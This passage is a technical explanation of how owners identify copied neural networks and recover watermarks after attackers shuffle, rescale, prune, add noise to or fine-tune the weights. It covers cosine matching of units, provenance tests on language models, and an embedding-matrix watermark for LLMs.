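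To check for this, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, using different starting weights and a different order of training data. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The researchers report no false positives, although the last value is below 0.05. If the four values were independent, at least one would be this low by chance about 10% of the time. But the values fell at every step, as they would if the models were gradually learning the same units. Eighteen billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training, so a longer run would be a better control. The results for the 141 independent pairs are reassuring, and the p-values for related models are so small that an auditor could use a cutoff far below 0.05.

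### Retrained and pruned layers

In another experiment, the researchers replaced a feed-forward layer of Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with a new layer twice as wide. They started it from random weights and trained it to reproduce the old layer's outputs. They did this separately for all 32 layers, and the test still found each new layer related to the corresponding layer of Llama 2.

None of the new units descended from an original unit, yet enough of them matched for the test to detect the relationship. A low value can therefore mean either that someone copied a layer's weights or that the layer learned to imitate the original closely. Each layer in the experiment was trained on the original layer's outputs, so the result doesn't show that imitating only a model's final outputs would have the same effect.

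The researchers use this kind of imitation to test models that lack gate and up weights. They train a gated layer to reproduce an ordinary layer from each model, then compare the two gated layers. The comparison gave 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and the original GPT, which was trained independently.

The test can also find related parts of models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared all 32 blocks of the larger model with all 28 blocks of the smaller one, counting p-values below 0.0001 as matches. If the blocks were unrelated, these 896 comparisons would produce about 0.09 false matches on average. The results indicated which blocks Meta had kept. In the first block, the 8,192 remaining units matched units spread across the full range of 14,336 positions in the original, so Meta had not simply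 kept the first 8,192.

The tests don't show which of two related models came first, or whether both came from a third. They also require the weights of both models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests that don't need the suspect model's weights. Instead, the developer needs the original training data and either a large amount of text from the suspect model or enough computing power to retrain several language models.

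## Matching units by their weights instead

An owner with full access to a suspect model can skip the triggers and compare the units' weights directly. This takes less computation and works well if the copy has the same structure as the original. Triggers are still useful when an attacker has changed the weights in ways that do not affect the responses.

### Sorting by norm

The simplest approach sorts the units of a layer by the norm, or length, of their incoming weight vectors. It requires no reference model, but small changes to the weights can alter the order. In the VGG-16 layer that De Sousa Trias and colleagues examined, the smallest gap between two norms was about 0.00001.

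Such small gaps are normal in a wide layer. If 512 values fall at random within a range, the smallest gap between them is on average about 1/262,000 of the range. For a range of 2.6, that average is about 0.00001.

Rescaling also defeats the method, because multiplying a unit's weights by 10 multiplies its norm by 10. Dividing every vector by its norm removes the attacker's factor, but it also makes every norm 1, so the units can no longer be sorted by norm.

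*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* reviews other ways to sort the units after this division, such as by bias, by average response, or by the entries of the weight vector in dictionary order. It finds that with all of them, a small change can reverse the order of two very different units. For example, dictionary order puts (0.50, 0.9) before (0.51, −0.9). Adding 0.02 to the first entry of the first vector reverses the order, although the second entries still differ by 1.8. Comparing whole vectors with those of the reference model uses all the entries, so it takes that difference into account.

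### Matching by cosine similarity

De Sousa Trias and colleagues compare the directions of the weight vectors. The cosine similarity of an original unit's weights $w_i$ and a suspect unit's weights $\tilde w_j$ is

$$\cos(w_i,\tilde w_j)=\frac{w_i\cdot\tilde w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert\tilde w_j\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The algorithm works from front to back:

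1. In the first hidden layer, it calculates the cosine for every pair of an original unit and a suspect unit.
2. For each original unit, it chooses the suspect unit with the highest cosine.
3. It puts the suspect units in the original order and reorders the next layer's incoming weights to match.
4. It repeats these steps for each later layer except the output layer.

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes and shuffles the network with units A, B and C. The table gives the cosines, leaving out the biases.

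| Unit in the copy | A: (1, 1) | B: (1, −1) | C: (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: (−0.8, 1.1) | 0.16 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| Second: (1.2, 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Third: (0.9, −1.2) | −0.14 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The copy's units are therefore C, A and B, in that order.

Suppose these units feed a second hidden layer with two units, D and E. Their weights from A, B and C are (2, −1, 4) for D and (4, 2, −1) for E. In the shuffled copy, D's weights follow the order C, A, B and become (4, 2, −1), the same as E's in the original. If the owner compared this layer first, D's copy would have a cosine of 1 with E and only 0.10 with D. After step 3, its weights are (2, −1, 4) again and the match is correct.

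A few matching mistakes in one layer do little harm in the next. If 2% of the incoming channels are in the wrong place, a unit's cosine similarity with its original falls to about 0.98. But the method matches each original unit separately, so it can match two of them to the same suspect unit. Solving an assignment problem, as in the previous sections, would prevent this.

### Tests on nine networks

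The researchers tested the method on nine architectures and five datasets, covering image classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection and video compression. In each network, they shuffled the units in the penultimate layer, altered the weights and measured the percentage of units that the algorithm returned to their original positions.

After fine-tuning for up to 10% of the original training time, this was 100% for all nine networks. The next table shows the results for harsher changes. The noise level is the standard deviation of the added noise divided by the standard deviation of the layer's weights.

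| Network | Noise level 1 | Noise level 10 | 2-bit weights | 99% of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 94.9 | 100 | 99.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 12.9 | 31.5 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 100 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 78.8 |
| ViT-b-32 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 95.4 |
| MobileNetV3 | 100 | 43.1 | 100 | 86.5 |
| DeepLab-v3 | 100 | 12.9 | 100 | 90.2 |
| YOLO-v5n | 75.7 | 5.5 | 56.5 | 25.9 |
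| DVC | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 |

Many of the failures occurred in networks that no longer worked. With 2-bit weights, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 misclassified 99.9% of images. VGG-16 misclassified 88%, close to the 90% expected from guessing, yet the algorithm found every unit.

However, the algorithm failed to match many units in some damaged networks that were still useful. Pruning 99% of the layer's weights raised ResNet-101's error only from 22.6% to 26.0%, but the algorithm misplaced a fifth of the units. De Sousa Trias and colleagues attribute the small rise in error to the network's shortcuts, which carry information around the pruned layer. At noise level 7, the algorithm recovered 41% of DeepLab-v3's units, although segmentation error had risen only from 32% to 38%.

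The fine-tuning test was fairly mild because the researchers resumed the original training on the same task. ViT-b-32's error stayed within 0.01 percentage points of its starting value, so its weights may have changed very little. Training on a different task could change them more. The researchers also shuffled only one layer, so they did not test the front-to-back procedure on a fully shuffled network.

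### Why strong noise often does not matter

The algorithm finds a unit as long as its cosine with the original is higher than that of every wrong candidate. Unrelated weight vectors with $d$ entries typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$, positive or negative, so long vectors rarely look alike by chance. At noise level $\Omega$, a unit's cosine with its own original falls to about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\Omega^2}}$$

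At level 10, this is 0.10. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units with 512 incoming weights each. If the weights were independent random numbers, the best of the 2,047 wrong candidates would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, and the algorithm would find only about 13% of the units, which is very close to the reported 12.9% if this was the layer tested. The last feed-forward layer of ViT-b-32 has 768 units with 3,072 weights each. Under the same assumption about the weights, the best wrong candidate would have a cosine of only about 0.06, and the algorithm would find about 99% of the units.

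On YOLO-v5n, the algorithm misplaced a quarter of the units at noise level 1. That noise lowers the cosine with the original weights only to about 0.71, so chance resemblance doesn't explain the errors. Some of the misplaced units probably had similar weights before the noise was added. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/255, and YOLO-v5's detection layers have 255 channels, so the units may come from one of those layers. The channels form three sets of 85 that do the same job for boxes of different shapes, which could explain the similarity.

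### Same responses, different weights

De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two units in VGG-16 whose responses to an image had a cosine of 1, although the cosine of their weights was −0.02. Each unit has 2,304 weights, and two random sets of that many weights would typically have a cosine of about this size.

The ReLU makes such agreement easier. It replaced the units' negative sums with zeros, which made their responses more alike than their sums. Each response was a 4 × 4 grid, and if two units are active at only one of the 16 positions, and it is the same position for both, their grids are proportional whatever their weights.

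Two units can also respond identically because the inputs vary too little. For example, units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) respond identically to (1, 1) and (3, 3), but the input (1, 0) distinguishes them. The result for VGG-16 therefore shows that poorly chosen triggers can fail to distinguish two units, but other triggers might still distinguish them.

No trigger can separate units that always output zero, but comparing the units' weights usually can. This matters if a watermark is stored in those weights.

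But an attacker can also exploit these units to disrupt weight matching. If a unit in the previous layer never responds, the next layer's weights on it have no effect, so an attacker can set them to anything. Suppose unit D has a fourth incoming weight of 0.1 from such a unit, and the attacker changes it to 50. D's responses stay the same, but the cosine between its original and new weights falls from 1 to 0.11. An owner can leave these weights out of the comparison, but finding them may require running inputs through the network. De Sousa Trias and colleagues did not test this attack.

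### Rescaling and norms

Cosine similarity ignores positive rescaling. If an attacker multiplies a unit's incoming weights by 4, their cosine with the original weights is still 1, so the owner finds the unit but doesn't notice the change. The owner can get the factor from the ratio of the norms, then undo the rescaling by dividing the incoming weights and bias by 4 and multiplying the outgoing weights by 4. After fine-tuning, the ratio only approximates the factor because training also changes the norm.

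The norm check also guards against tampering. An attacker can rescale units without adjusting the next layer, which changes what the network does. In one demonstration, De Sousa Trias and colleagues altered a network in this way so that it stopped detecting pedestrians, while every cosine remained 1. They measured the effect on a unit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two probability distributions are the same. If a unit's sums follow a normal distribution with mean zero, multiplying the weights by $c$ gives a divergence of

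$$\ln c+\frac{1}{2c^2}-\frac12$$

For $c$ = 2, this is 0.32.

Rescaling in an earlier layer causes a different problem because it changes the direction of the next layer's weights. If an attacker multiplies A's responses by 0.1, the weights from A must grow tenfold to compensate, and D's weights become (20, −1, 4). Their cosine is 0.61 with D's original weights but 0.79 with E's. The printed algorithm only reorders the units, so the owner must add a step that corrects the norms in each layer before matching the next.

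### The criticism of the trigger scheme

De Sousa Trias and colleagues say the 2021 trigger scheme of Li and colleagues seems ineffective. They object that it never identified 100% of the units and that its developers tested it only on the first layers of a network.

The first objection is correct but weak, because the few remaining errors may have come from units that always output zero, which no set of triggers can tell apart.

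The second objection is fair, since the scheme's developers tested only the second and third layers. But the tests of cosine matching also covered only one layer per network. De Sousa Trias and colleagues neither tested nor cited NeuronMap, which compares full response vectors and worked in much deeper layers. Their criticism therefore applies to one set of triggers and one decoder, and doesn't show that weights identify units better than responses do.

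### Restoring the order in language models

*Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses cosine matching on a language model's embedding matrix, which has one row for each token (a word or part of a word) and one column for each coordinate of the residual stream. The owner hides the watermark in the rows of randomly chosen tokens. An attacker who shuffles the coordinates reorders the entries of every row.

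To restore the order of the coordinates, the owner compares the columns of the embedding matrix, one per coordinate, with those of the original model and matches the most similar ones. The embedding matrix suits this because it comes first in the network, so there are no earlier layers to align, and the tokenizer fixes the order of the tokens. Each column also has one weight per token, and with tens of thousands of tokens, unrelated columns are unlikely to look alike. The method works only if the attacker keeps the coordinates separate. If the attacker rotates the residual stream, each column becomes a mixture of the original columns, so no one-to-one match exists.

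The watermark values solve a set of linear equations whose coefficients come from the embeddings and the first attention layer. During verification, the owner checks whether the equations still give results close to zero, then repeats the calculation with randomly shuffled weights for comparison. A position counts as a match if its result ranks near the top of this comparison.

Guo and colleagues tested Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B, with 50 watermark positions in each. One version of the scheme protects a single copy, and the other gives each user a different mark.

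- **No attack:** The owner detected the watermark in every case.
- **Storage with fewer bits:** Detection stayed at 100% with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, except for the multi-user version of Gemma-2B at 4 bits, where it fell to 84%.
- **Pruning:** Detection was almost 100% after pruning 10% of the network. Above 30%, the models lost much of their accuracy.
- **Fine-tuning:** After training on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, between 64% and 100% of the positions ranked in the top 20%.

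The researchers estimate that if 80% of positions rank that high, independently of each other, and a claim needs 30 of the 50, the owner succeeds 99.96% of the time. For Gemma-2B, they assume a rate of 70% and lower the requirement to 28 positions, which gives a success rate of 98.77%. At the lowest measured rate of 64%, the same formula gives about 91%.

None of these tests measures how well the owner can restore the order. Guo and colleagues list resistance to shuffling among the scheme's advantages, but they report no experiment on it. They cite De Sousa Trias and colleagues for the method's reliability, whose experiments included a vision transformer but no language model.

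### Weights and triggers compared

De Sousa Trias and colleagues tried both methods on VGG-16. Matching with one trigger per unit reportedly worked after every kind of change they made, and cosine matching largely did too. They gave no success rates for the triggers, so the results don't show which method tolerates more change. The next table compares what the two methods require. Its storage figures are for the 512-unit VGG-16 layer, and its response figures assume 100 triggers fed in at the network's input.

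| | Matching weights | Matching responses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored record | 1.18 million weights, plus 1.73 million for the seven earlier layers | 51,200 responses, plus the triggers |
| Reordering in earlier layers | The owner must undo it first | No effect |
| Rescaling in earlier layers | The owner must undo it first | No effect |
| Extra units in the previous layer | The owner must remove them first | No effect if they leave the output unchanged |
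| Retraining | Mainly changes in the unit's own weights matter | Changes in all earlier layers can matter |
| Units that never respond | Can usually be distinguished | Can't be distinguished |

The difference in storage rarely matters, because an owner normally keeps the original model. If the triggers are random, the owner can also store the seed of the random-number generator instead of the inputs.

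Triggers should stay secret, but the reference weights don't have to if the owner uses the version that was released. The version from before watermarking is more sensitive because comparing it with the released version could reveal where the watermark is, so Riaño and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have it.

Matching units by their weights may work better after retraining, because fine-tuning the earlier layers can change a unit's responses even if its own weights stay the same. The experiments don't settle this, because cosine matching recovered every unit after mild fine-tuning, while the NeuronMap paper reports how often watermark verification succeeded, not how many units the method matched.

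Researchers who merge separately trained networks have also considered both methods. *Model Merging* (2026) describes each as an assignment problem. Matching weights requires no data, but finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method solves every case. Existing algorithms therefore work on one layer at a time. A copy of a network is easier to align because its weights derive from the original's, so an owner can match each layer by its incoming weights alone, starting at the first layer and working forward.

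*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes weight matching as more efficient because it doesn't involve running the network, but less accurate because it ignores the data. It is unclear whether this applies to watermarking, because an alignment is good for merging if it produces an accurate combined network, whereas a watermark owner needs to find the unit that came from a particular original unit.

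Outgoing weights can also help identify units. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and matches the vectors with the Hungarian algorithm. This works well in networks with one hidden layer, because the outgoing weights lead to output classes whose order is fixed. In a deeper network, the order of the outgoing weights depends on the order of the units in the next hidden layer, which the attacker may also have shuffled. Rescaling a unit multiplies one half of its vector and divides the other by the same factor, so an owner would have to normalise the two halves separately.

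Triggers are still useful when the incoming weights no longer match the original ones, for example after an attacker splits units in the previous layer or rotates a transformer's residual stream. An owner can also combine the two methods. CANON, the recovery method in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, first uses responses to find and merge redundant units, then compares the remaining units' weights with those of the original model.
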